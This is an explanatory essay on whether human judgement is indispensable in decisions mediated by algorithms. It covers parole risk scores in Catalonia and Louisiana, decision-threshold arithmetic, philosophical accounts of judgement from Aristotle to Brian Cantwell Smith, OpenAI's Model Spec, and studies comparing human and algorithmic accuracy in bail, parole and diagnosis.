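# Human judgement in AI-mediated decisions, and whether technology can serve human purposes

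## What does it mean to ask whether human judgement is indispensable?

Algorithms now advise on, and sometimes make, decisions about people that officials and professionals used to make. Prison authorities use them to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, banks to assess borrowers, employers to sort job applicants, and public agencies to work out who qualifies for housing assistance or unemployment benefit. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much of this work people should hand over, and some of their disagreement would remain even if the algorithms were always right.

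In the Harvard Gazette's *Great promise but potential for peril* (2020), the Harvard political philosopher Michael Sandel named three areas of ethical concern about AI: privacy and surveillance, bias and discrimination, and the role of human judgement. He said debates about privacy and bias were already familiar, although he worried that AI lends human prejudice "a kind of scientific credibility". The "hardest question", he said, was whether smart machines can outthink us, or whether some elements of human judgement are "indispensable in deciding some of the most important things in life".

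The phrase "most important things in life" covers private choices as well as public ones. The Harvard Gazette's *Will tech change what it means to be human?* (2024) describes a Harvard event where Sandel asked the audience whom they would trust more to find their life partner, a dating app or their mother. Either answer hands the choice to someone or something else. People have always relied on parents, doctors and judges, so delegation alone cannot be what troubles Sandel. Judgement means deciding what a particular case calls for when no rule settles it, and taking responsibility for the decision. How much judgement a person gives up depends on how the delegation works.

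### Degrees of delegation

A driver can ignore the route that a navigation app suggests, so the driver still decides. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes two cases with more automation. A bank employee who reads an AI system's assessment of a customer's credit, and then grants or refuses the loan, makes a partly automatic decision. A spam filter works fully automatically. In practice, the loan decision can also become fully automatic in effect, because an employee without the time or skill to examine the case may "rubber stamp" the computer's recommendation, and may welcome the chance to shed some responsibility. A delegated decision is therefore best understood as one that an algorithm makes, or shapes so strongly that people rarely depart from its advice.

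On that definition it is not always obvious whether a decision has been delegated. Prison staff in Catalonia interview inmates and enter their findings into a tool named RisCanvi, which rates the risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. About a hundred staff members act as "validators" and decide whether that rating is right. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, says that the result guides the decision without dictating it, and that the validators' rating matches the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases. This does not prove that the validators defer to the tool, since two competent readers of the same file should often agree. But Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a Barcelona researcher who has studied the tool, finds it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient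 than the professionals. If staff would be stricter on their own, yet almost always agree with the tool, some of them are probably adjusting to it. Neither the match rate nor the leniency finding comes from a direct test of that. Judges also treat the prison administration as the decision-maker, which makes it very hard for an inmate to appeal against the score.

A Louisiana law turned a similar tool from a source of advice into something close to automation. State officials and university researchers built the TIGER score about a decade ago to identify which classes or counselling a prisoner needed. From 2018 the parole board considered it alongside other evidence. In 2021 the board unanimously freed Alonzo Allen, who had a moderate score, after a warden praised his efforts and a board member asked whether the score might be wrong. A 2024 law then limited parole for people already in prison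 to those with a low score. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had the same score as Allen and a similar criminal history. Two months before his hearing, prison officials wrote to him that he was no longer eligible. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have moderate or high scores, though not all of them would otherwise qualify for parole.

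In Louisiana, a moderate or high score automatically rules a prisoner out before anyone has looked at the case, while a low score earns only a hearing, at which release needs a unanimous vote. The board freed 185 prisoners in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the previous two, according to a later ProPublica analysis. The score explains only part of the drop. The law also required a longer clean disciplinary record, Landry appointed five of the seven board members, and an earlier reform had already released many of the easier cases. The arrangement was still in place in May 2026, when Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, described the governor as having largely ceded the board's power to an algorithm.

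### Prediction and decision

A risk score is a prediction of how likely something is. Decision-makers also have to weigh how bad each possible error would be, so two boards that accept the same prediction can reasonably decide differently.

Suppose a parole board believes that a prisoner will reoffend, if released, with probability p. It can make two mistakes. It can keep in prison someone who would have done no harm; call the harm of that D. Or it can release someone who goes on to reoffend; call that harm R. If correct decisions cost nothing, keeping the prisoner carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × D, and release carries an expected harm of p × R. Detention does less expected harm when p × R is greater than (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to:

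p > D / (D + R)

Suppose the risk is 30%. A board that thinks a wrongful release and a needless detention equally bad has a threshold of 50% and should release the prisoner. A board that thinks a wrongful release four times as bad has a threshold of 20% and should detain the same prisoner. The decision changes from release to detention once a board thinks a wrongful release more than two and a third times as bad as a needless detention. A better algorithm might give a more accurate risk than 30%, but it would not settle how bad one error is relative to the other.

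Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace the formula to a 1975 medical paper by Pauker and Kassirer on when to treat a patient who may be ill. *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) uses a fraction of the same form for a judge's choice between jail and release before trial. Thresholds can be very low. One American guideline suggests considering preventive drugs for breast cancer once a woman's predicted five-year risk passes 1.66%. Under the formula, that threshold implies that failing to give the drug to a woman who needed it is about 59 times as bad as giving it to one who did not.

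One way to estimate D and R is to ask people, as Stevenson and Mayson (2022) did. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* reports their survey, which asked people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime. Respondents rated one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault, according to The Appeal's *Virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail*. Those who had experienced jail or crime, personally or in their families, gave almost the same median answers as everyone else. If a month in jail is as bad as the assault it might prevent, D equals R, and only a greater than 50% risk of that assault could justify the month. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing risk tool can pick out people dangerous enough to detain. Their survey concerns people awaiting trial, whom the law presumes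 innocent, so its numbers do not carry over directly to prisoners serving a sentence.

The formula also makes the moral assumption that detaining someone who would have reoffended does no harm, although that person loses the same month. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) instead counts a harm for every detention, measured in units of crime prevented. A board using that method should detain only when p is greater than D/R. With R at four times D, the threshold rises from 20% to 25%. With equal harms it rises from 50% to 100%, so the board would never detain anyone. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, calls decision thresholds "value-laden" and regards the expected-harm approach as one moral position among several. Detaining a harmless person arguably violates a right, and it is an open question how to weigh a risk of violating rights against a risk of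 harm.

Dominitz and Manski show that when the prediction model is correct, nothing is lost if technicians supply the prediction and leave the weighing to someone else. When the model is wrong, as they think most models in use are, the threshold that would suit a correct model may be a poor one. Whether an error matters depends on the threshold. If a 45% risk is estimated at 30%, the error doesn't change the decision when the cut-off is 50%, but it produces the wrong decision when the cut-off is 40%. The best threshold can also vary from person to person, while official guidelines tend to set one for everybody. Alexander's family fears that he will not live through the five years left of his sentence, so a needless detention would plausibly harm him more than it would a healthy man of 30, but Louisiana's cut-off makes no allowance for that.

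Economists sometimes use the word "judgment" for this weighing. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines it as the effort of working out the payoff in each possible situation, and argues that better prediction makes judgment more valuable as long as the judgment is not too difficult. This is narrower than judgement in Sandel's question. Once somebody has written down the payoffs, a computer can apply them to every later case. The gap between prediction and decision therefore shows that a person must supply the values at some point, but not that a person must decide each case.

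### Ability, standing and civic life

Sandel framed his question as a choice between two claims, that machines can outthink us or that human judgement is indispensable. Both could be true, because human judgement can be indispensable for different purposes. Sandel's technique of removing one objection to see whether another remains helps to separate these purposes. At the 2024 event he showed a clip in which the actor Michael B. Jordan objected to using AI to resurrect dead film stars such as Sidney Poitier, because Poitier had not agreed to it. Sandel asked what Jordan would think if Poitier had consented. Jordan was still troubled, so he must have had another reason for objecting. Applying the same test to parole reveals three separate arguments for keeping people in charge.

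The ability argument is that people should decide because machines judge worse, and it may stop holding as the evidence changes. Alonzo Allen has stayed sober and in work since his release, which seems to support the board's judgement. But a single success proves little, because a score of this kind can at best show that 40 of 100 similar prisoners will reoffend, not which 40. The tools in these parole cases are also crude by present standards; RisCanvi uses no machine learning. The general-purpose AI models of late 2026 can read a long case file, write out reasons for a decision and respond to objections. *Is there a philosopher in the house?* (Boles, 2026) reports a Harvard panel that September at which technology insiders called for scientists and humanists to talk to each other. Anyone who defends human decisions on ability alone has to expect that defence to cover fewer decisions over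 time. Still, wherever machines do judge worse, that is reason enough to keep people in charge, even for someone who doesn't care who answers for a decision or what citizens learn from making one.

Even if every TIGER score were correct, Alexander would still have received a letter instead of a hearing. He said that officials told him nothing he did could change his score, and compared this to "walking into a brick wall". The standing argument is that people should decide because only a person can answer for the decision, by giving real reasons for it and taking responsibility. It does not depend on people making kinder or wiser decisions. In August 2025 a single board member blocked the release of Ray Soileau, who was in prison for punching his mother and fighting the police, although his mother begged for his release and a local police chief's deputy vouched for him. The board member may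 have been mistaken, but she heard him out and gave him her reasons. Defenders of Louisiana's law can reply that the legislators who passed it answer for its results. The question is then whether that is enough, when none of them considered Alexander's case.

According to the civic argument, people should decide because those who stop judging lose a capacity that self-government needs. This argument would apply even if a small body of excellent officials, all human, decided every public question correctly and explained themselves to anyone who asked. Neither ability nor standing would give a reason to object, yet everyone else would have stopped deciding anything. In a 2026 conversation with the economist Daron Acemoglu, in *Recuperar la democracia del mercado*, Sandel described moral reasoning as moving back and forth between particular dilemmas and general principles, and said that citizenship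 requires each of us to be a philosopher to some degree. If that is right, citizens need cases to practise on, and his hope that education will keep technology serving human purposes depends on some being left for them to decide. The argument has no force against spam filters, and applies most strongly where a community works out what its members owe one another, including when a prisoner has earned release.

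## What is judgement, and how does it differ from calculation?

Louisiana's parole law has a difficulty that Aristotle described in the fourth century BC. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that all law is general, but that on some matters no general statement is correct in every case. Legislators therefore write for what usually happens, knowing that they will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle blames neither them nor the law for the error, which is "in the nature of the thing" because human affairs vary so much. When a case arises that the legislators did not foresee, he thinks the right course is to say what they would have said had they been present. He calls this correction equity, and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

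Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old, lost a parole hearing because of his risk score. An equitable official would ask whether the legislators had such a man in mind, because equity lets officials fill gaps that legislators left by oversight, but not undo what they intended. Perhaps the legislators did not think of such cases. But they may have wanted a cut-off precisely because it allows no exceptions, in which case they foresaw people like Alexander and accepted the result.

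Recognising an exception takes what Aristotle calls practical wisdom, the capacity to deliberate well about what is good for people and to act on it. In Book 6 of the same work, he says this requires knowledge of particulars. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make a patient healthy than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Aristotle says knowledge of particulars comes with experience, which is why the young can excel at mathematics but not at practical wisdom.

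Aristotle says that deliberating and calculating are the same thing, and he contrasts practical wisdom with cleverness, the ability to reach whatever goal one happens to have. A clever person can reason flawlessly towards a bad goal, but for Aristotle practical wisdom also requires good aims. He also distinguishes it from technical skill, because we think better of a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose than of one who can't help it, but worse of a person who does wrong on purpose. On this account, a machine whose answers fitted every case perfectly might still be clever without being practically wise.

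### Rules for applying rules

Aristotle's difficulty arises with unusual cases, but the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant found one that arises whenever anybody applies a rule. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he defines judgement as the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule, and asks whether further rules could supply that ability. If a parole board's rule is that reformed prisoners should go free, the board has to determine whether this prisoner has reformed. Somebody might add that three years without a serious offence in prison counts as reform, but then the board has to determine whether last year's scuffle was serious. A definition of "serious" would raise the same question about its own terms, and so on without end. At some point somebody has to see whether the case fits without consulting another rule.

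Kant concludes that judgement "can be practised only, and cannot be taught". A physician, a judge or a ruler may know excellent rules, and even teach them, yet stumble in applying them, either because they lack the talent or because they have not had enough practice with examples. Kant calls examples the "go-cart of judgment", after the wheeled frame that helps a small child to walk. He is also wary of them, because they rarely fit a rule exactly, and people who rely on them can end up using rules as formulas rather than principles.

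In the *Critique of Judgement*, Kant separates determining judgement, where we already have the general rule and must fit the particular case under it, from reflecting judgement, where we have only the particular case and must find a general idea that suits it. A judge who applies a statute starts with the rule. A court that meets a kind of harm no statute names is in much the same position as someone making a reflecting judgement, though Kant was thinking of nature rather than courts.

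Hannah Arendt, the twentieth-century political theorist, applied another idea from Kant's discussion of taste in that book to politics. Kant says that to escape the illusions of our private situation, we should compare our judgement with the possible judgements of others, more than with their actual ones, and imagine ourselves in everyone else's place. For Arendt, citizens judge public questions this way, by imagining how the matter looks from other people's positions and then making up their own minds. Using a computer to predict every voter's answer would not be judgement in this sense, because, as with an opinion poll, we would only learn which views people already hold.

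### Deciding and choosing

Arendt also wrote of American policymakers in the Vietnam era that they "did not judge; they calculated". The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum quoted the line in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, as David Berry recounts in *The Limits of Computation*. Ten years earlier, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Weizenbaum had published ELIZA, a program that parodied a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what users typed and turning their sentences back into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it.

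Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* separates deciding from choosing. In the Social Science Research Council's summary, deciding is a computation that somebody could eventually program, while choosing is the product of judgement, which can compare apples and oranges without first turning both into numbers. The survey in which Americans weighed time in jail against being the victim of a crime illustrates the difference. Its respondents chose, because they had no formula for comparing a day's liberty with a burglary. A computer that applied their answers to a thousand defendants would only decide. As an economist could point out, every choice implies a rate of exchange, as the breast cancer guideline did, even if nobody had a number in mind. But that number describes a choice already made, and doesn't tell us whether it was a good one.

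Weizenbaum argued that some tasks should not go to computers even if computers can do them. In a passage that Berry quotes in *Judging Computation* (2024), he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that these may sometimes be correct, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He also argues more modestly that because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. This second argument would no longer apply if somebody found a way to make them wise. The first would still apply, but it needs an account of what makes a basis unacceptable.

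Elsewhere in the book, Weizenbaum objects that a computer's decision is a determined calculation that "could have only one outcome". This is not enough to distinguish judgement from calculation, because today's language models usually pick among likely next words with some randomness, and nobody thinks this makes them wiser. His 1972 complaint that no human is any longer responsible for what the machine says is a better starting point. It concerns responsibility, so it would apply even to a wise machine.

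### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith, a professor at the University of Toronto, tries to identify what computers lack. He uses "reckoning" for calculation, however powerful, by a system that does not understand what its representations are about. The University of Toronto's page on the book describes his idea of judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action.

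Smith knew how well machine learning works. The AI programmers of the 1970s and 1980s described the world as distinct objects with definite properties. Elliott Hauser, in a review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls the absurd results, such as a system that might propose boiling a kidney to cure an infection. Neural networks avoid much of this because they work from masses of fine detail instead of ready-made concepts. Smith still classes them as reckoning because he objects to how a system relates to the world, and more detail does not change that.

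For Smith, judgement requires a system to direct itself at the world and not only at its data. It must distinguish an object from a representation of it, and what is actual from what is possible or impossible. Things must matter to it, whereas computers, in a phrase Smith borrows from the philosopher John Haugeland, "don't give a damn". It must also defer to the world by changing its picture when the picture and the facts disagree.

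In one of his examples, someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive, and a trickster swaps the stick just before the copying starts. The computer writes the file to the wrong stick. A distracted person would make the same mistake, but the computer cannot distinguish the particular stick its user meant from whatever fits the description "the stick in the drive".

The example has less force against the AI agents of 2026. A program can read a stick's serial number, and a language model that learns of the swap can explain what went wrong and copy the file again. Smith could answer that the model still doesn't care which stick holds the file. But his case would then rest on caring, the part of his account he describes least precisely, rather than on anything the system can't do. In *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, Lucy Keer, a sympathetic reader,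 could not always tell whether he was describing a specific mechanism or leaving room for a future theory. In one passage she quotes, judgement is "something like phronesis", Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, and includes prudence and even virtue.

### Which tasks need judgement?

Smith wrote that he was terrified that people would give reckoning systems tasks that need judgement, but he offers no test for identifying those tasks. If we define them as the tasks machines do badly, the answer changes with every generation of machines. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people took skill at mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but they came to regard the work as mindless after machines took it over. If "needs judgement" only means "beyond present machines", it can't be a reason to keep machines away from any task.

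Older accounts of judgement offer tests that do not mention machines. For Aristotle, a matter calls for judgement when no general statement about it is correct in every case. Parole decisions fit that description, but so does identifying junk mail, which spam filters do well enough. Kant's test is wider, since he holds that applying any rule takes judgement. Both philosophers show the limits of explicit rules, but not the limits of calculation. Before machine learning, there was little reason to suppose that these limits could differ.

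We can turn Arendt's idea into a narrower test, under which a question needs judgement when people see it from different standpoints and have to live together with the answer. Examples are what a prisoner must do to earn release and whom a hospital should treat first when it cannot treat everyone. The test gives the same result however good machines become. But because it picks out tasks by what is at stake between people, it supports Weizenbaum's claim that computers ought not to do certain things more than it supports any claim that they cannot.

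Some philosophers would reject even that. For a utilitarian, the right action is the one that produces the most welfare, and a hard case is just one that needs a longer calculation. Thomas Hobbes had already defined reason as "nothing but reckoning" in the seventeenth century. So we can say which tasks need judgement without referring to what machines currently fail at, but only by taking a side in moral philosophy.

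### Learning from cases

Kant's regress counts against any attempt to write judgement out as a list of instructions, which is roughly what the early AI programmers tried to do. Current systems learn mostly from examples. Training adjusts a network until its responses fit the examples, so no engineer writes a rule for recognising sarcasm. Kant thought that people sharpen their judgement through examples and practice, so his argument does not show that a system which learns this way must fail.

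Following a rule doesn't always require a further act of interpretation, either. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026), which draws on the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, describes rules that are built into the architecture of a mind and guide its inferences directly, without the thinker taking a stand on them. If people have such rules, the regress stops at something fairly mechanical in us too. But having a rule is different from assessing it. A mind might be built to infer from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" that it rained. That rule is definite but bad, and nothing in the mind's design would reveal the fault, whereas equity depends on somebody noticing when a rule has gone wrong.

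Learning from cases faces a problem that Ludwig Wittgenstein raised and Saul Kripke sharpened. Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", Kripke's invented rule, which matches addition for small numbers and gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. The past answers don't settle which rule the person was following. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) applies the puzzle to language models, arguing that a model's dispositions give no reason to believe it will go on correctly outside the range of cases that formed them. An engineer could in principle program such a network with any computable procedure, but that doesn't settle what the network learns from examples.

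The puzzle applies to people too, because their past answers are also finite. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) presents Wittgenstein's response as an appeal to custom, training and agreement. On this view, following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others can correct you. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* argues that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, while a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, a frozen record of judgements about fixed cases.

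That describes a test fairly well, but it fits a model in use less well, because users contradict the model and developers retrain it. The extent of the asymmetry depends on whether corrections reach the system, and in Alexander's case they could not. The doubt is also greatest in unusual cases, which have the fewest past examples and where Aristotle thought equity was most necessary.

### Where instructions run out

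OpenAI now asks its models for something very like equity. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to "exercise good judgment" in cases their instructions do not cover, while still following what people intend and staying under their control. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example from the Model Spec. A model helping someone compare job offers may rely on a preference the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided it states the assumption and lets the person correct it.

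Like Aristotle's legislators, the people who instruct a model cannot foresee everything. The Spec warns that a model which follows instructions only literally fails in the cases that its "users or governors did not fully anticipate". But it also forbids a model to decide privately what someone "really" wants. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a case in which a user asks for a chicken pad Thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask about the allergy, rather than ignore it or silently add a note to the new order. Mowshowitz finds the example odd, since few people with that allergy would order that dish, but it shows that OpenAI wants the model to spot the exception and the user to settle it. Aristotle's official must do both, because the legislators are not there to ask.

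OpenAI has not escaped Kant's regress, since an instruction to use judgement where instructions run out can't specify where they run out. Mowshowitz reads the Spec as still a set of principles and rules of action, unlike the constitution that OpenAI's rival Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. One rule he describes is that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. Smith held that judgement requires telling the actual from the merely possible, and he could take the need for such a rule as a sign that judgement is missing. An engineer could call it a sensible default for any agent that others can fool, people included. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company says that its current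 models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and that it is exploring new training methods to help them absorb its principles.

### Acting as judgement would

Even if those methods worked, and a model always did what a person of good judgement would do, we could still ask whether the model was committed to the result, meaning that getting things right mattered to it. Smith holds that only a committed system judges. Aristotle similarly held that people who do just acts unwillingly or out of ignorance are not thereby just. To be just, they have to choose those acts for their own sake.

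Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour and other mental states, doubt that commitment is anything more than this. We would be persuaded that a parole officer was committed if she reread the file when something looked odd, admitted her mistakes, objected to a bad order, and took trouble over prisoners who could do nothing for her in return. On the functionalist view, a system that did all this, in strange cases as well as familiar ones, would be committed too. A more modest reply doesn't depend on any view of the mind. Even if the officer has something inside her that the system lacks, prisoners lose nothing if the system reliably protects their interests.

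One answer to the functionalist is that commitment gives us grounds to trust someone in situations that nobody has tested. A good record is consistent with more than one way of continuing, as the quus example shows, and a person who cares about being right has a reason to continue correctly. Functionalists can accept this, but they will say that it calls for better evidence about the system, and that we have only conduct to judge people by as well. Human commitment is also unreliable. Hauser points out that racism and sexism existed in people long before they reached algorithms, and an official who stamps files without reading them has a capacity for judgement that does not help the applicant. Smith concedes that people often fall short of his ideal, but replies that criticising them for it shows we have not forgotten the norm. That gives us a reason to keep expecting judgement of officials,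 but it is not evidence that a particular official exercised any.

The other answer, Weizenbaum's, is that the basis of a decision matters as well as its content. A judge who reached the right sentence by tossing a coin would still have wronged the defendant. Functionalists can agree about the coin but deny that it resembles a system that takes account of the evidence, changes its conclusion when the evidence changes, and can identify which facts made the difference. If such a system's decision still wrongs the defendant, the fault would have to lie in the absence of a person who can answer for the sentence, rather than in how the system reached it.

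## Do people decide better than algorithms?

According to the ability argument, people should decide because machines judge worse. Researchers can test whether machines do judge worse by giving people and algorithms the same cases and counting the errors each makes. They were running such tests long before modern AI, and parole was among the first decisions they studied.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

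In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using the same information. Suppose a file lists a prisoner's age, record and test scores. In what Meehl called clinical prediction, a psychologist considers the file, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and predicts whether the prisoner will stay out of jail on parole. In statistical prediction, a formula combines the same facts in a fixed way, for instance by adding up points. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods, and the clinicians predicted better in none of them.

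*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, roughly half, neither had a clear lead. The clinicians' experience made little difference. Meehl made a stronger claim in a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, writing that no more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinician. Even when a formula is only as accurate as an expert, it costs far less.

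Many of the formulas were crude. In 1974 the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that even formulas with randomly chosen weights could beat people, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. The formulas' advantage therefore can't come from weighting each fact precisely. According to Kuncel (2013), people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. A psychologist may give a prisoner's age a lot of weight in one case and ignore it in the next, whereas a formula gives it the same weight every time.

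People also lose accuracy by trying to predict the exceptions. Suppose that 30 of every 100 prisoners with a certain record reoffend, and that both kinds of error count equally. A rule that predicts "will not reoffend" for all of them is right 70 times. A psychologist who knows the 30% figure and picks out 30 prisoners as reoffenders, with no other information, will be right only 58 times on average (about 49 of the 70 who do not reoffend and 9 of the 30 who do). The psychologist can beat the rule only if more than half of the prisoners picked out do reoffend, which is hard when fewer than a third of the whole group does.

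Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl's result requires a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and scoring based only on the average. Parole prediction meets these conditions if a board cares about its overall record. But a formula with the best average can still be wrong about one prisoner in a way that anyone who met him would notice.

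### Noise and bias

In their 2021 book *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein separate two kinds of error. Bias is error that leans the same way on average. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. Suppose the right sentence for a crime is five years. If one judge gives three years and another gives seven, the average is correct, so there is noise without bias. If both give seven, there is bias without noise. Squaring each error and taking the average gives 4 in both situations. In general:

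mean squared error = bias² + noise²

On this measure, the two-year errors count the same whether or not they cancel out, and a shorter sentence for someone else doesn't help the person serving seven years. The equation also means that reducing noise improves accuracy whatever the bias. A fixed formula has no noise because it always gives the same answer for the same file. It can still be biased, and it then repeats the bias in every case.

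Officials can differ widely in how they decide similar cases, as bail decisions in Houston show. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 22,000 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, on whether to release someone on a personal bond or demand cash. The same magistrate ruled the same way on cases that looked alike in the court's data 76% of the time, but different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time, which the researchers call close to random guessing. After the researchers set aside rulings that no simple model could explain, decision trees of at most five steps reproduced at least 85% of the decisions of 17 magistrates. So most magistrates followed something like a formula, but the formula varied between them. Two magistrates disagreed in an estimated 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

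The court's data leave out some of what magistrates hear, so a few of these pairs were probably less alike than they looked. But if all the magistrates hear a similar mix of cases, missing facts should make each one inconsistent with himself as well as with his colleagues. Most of the gap between 76% and 55% therefore seems to come from differences between magistrates. The gap doesn't show which of them decided well, because Manchanda and colleagues did not follow what defendants did afterwards.

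### The hungry judges

People can also be inconsistent from one hour to the next. In a 2020 online discussion that The Chautauquan Daily reported, Sandel said that judges' decisions tend to differ before and after lunch, whereas an algorithm doesn't get hungry or have low blood sugar.

In 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published a study of 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the share returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

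Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected the same year that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and within each prison they usually left prisoners without lawyers until last. Those prisoners are less likely to win parole whatever the time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they allowed for legal representation. In 2016 the psychologist Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings take longer than refusals, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will end each session with mostly refusals. His simulations produced a steep decline in this way without any hunger or tiredness. Fatigue may have some effect, but these objections make it unsafe to conclude that a prisoner's chances fall from 65% to nearly zero because the judge is hungry or tired.

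Sandel's wider point doesn't depend on the effect of lunch, since the Houston magistrates were inconsistent without it. But software can also respond to things that should not matter. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave two OpenAI models simplified criminal cases and varied the order of the incriminating and exonerating evidence. The order affected both models' judgements, though less in the newer model, GPT-5.2, and rewording the instructions did not reliably remove the effect.

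### Bail in New York

A bail judge has to predict what a defendant will do if released, so researchers can check the prediction against what happened. In a 2018 study, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues trained an algorithm on several years of cases from New York City. The judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then failed to appear in court. In the study's main simulations, "crime" meant missing a court date, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. Following the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. It could also reduce racial disparities. These results don't show whether missing a court date is the right thing to predict.

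Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge jails a man because he seems agitated in court. The algorithm has only his record, so it treats him like calmer people with the same record whom judges released. If the judge was right about him, the simulation counts his release as harmless when it would not have been, and overstates the algorithm's advantage.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this by using differences between judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose later conduct is on record, and let the algorithm choose ten of them to jail. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. The algorithm did better than the strict judges on this test, which doesn't require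 guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

However, the test can only show that the algorithm is better at choosing whom else to jail, not what would happen if it released people whom even lenient judges detain. The estimate of 41.9% less jailing therefore depends more heavily on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. The judges probably ranked defendants by risk less accurately than the algorithm did, but how many people New York could safely have released is much less certain.

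### Doctors

These older results concern algorithms that could use only facts already coded for them. Language models read ordinary text, so Recht's condition about machine-readable data now excludes much less than it did.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known medical comparison. It began as a preprint and appeared in *Science* in April 2026 without "superhuman" in its title. OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians each listed possible diagnoses for real cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital, at arrival, at first examination by a doctor, and at admission. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and when asked to guess, they mostly answered that they couldn't tell.

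According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the model named the correct diagnosis or a very close one on arrival in 67.1% of the 76 published cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two physicians. That is 51 cases against 42 for the better physician, a modest margin in a small sample. In the preprint, which used 79 cases, the model's lead over the better physician shrank from 11 percentage points on arrival, when there was least information, to 4 on admission.

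Brodeur and colleagues also tested decisions about how to manage a patient. On five written cases, the model's median score was 86%, compared with 34% for physicians using their usual references and 41% for physicians who also had GPT-4. On another set of cases, the model was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss.

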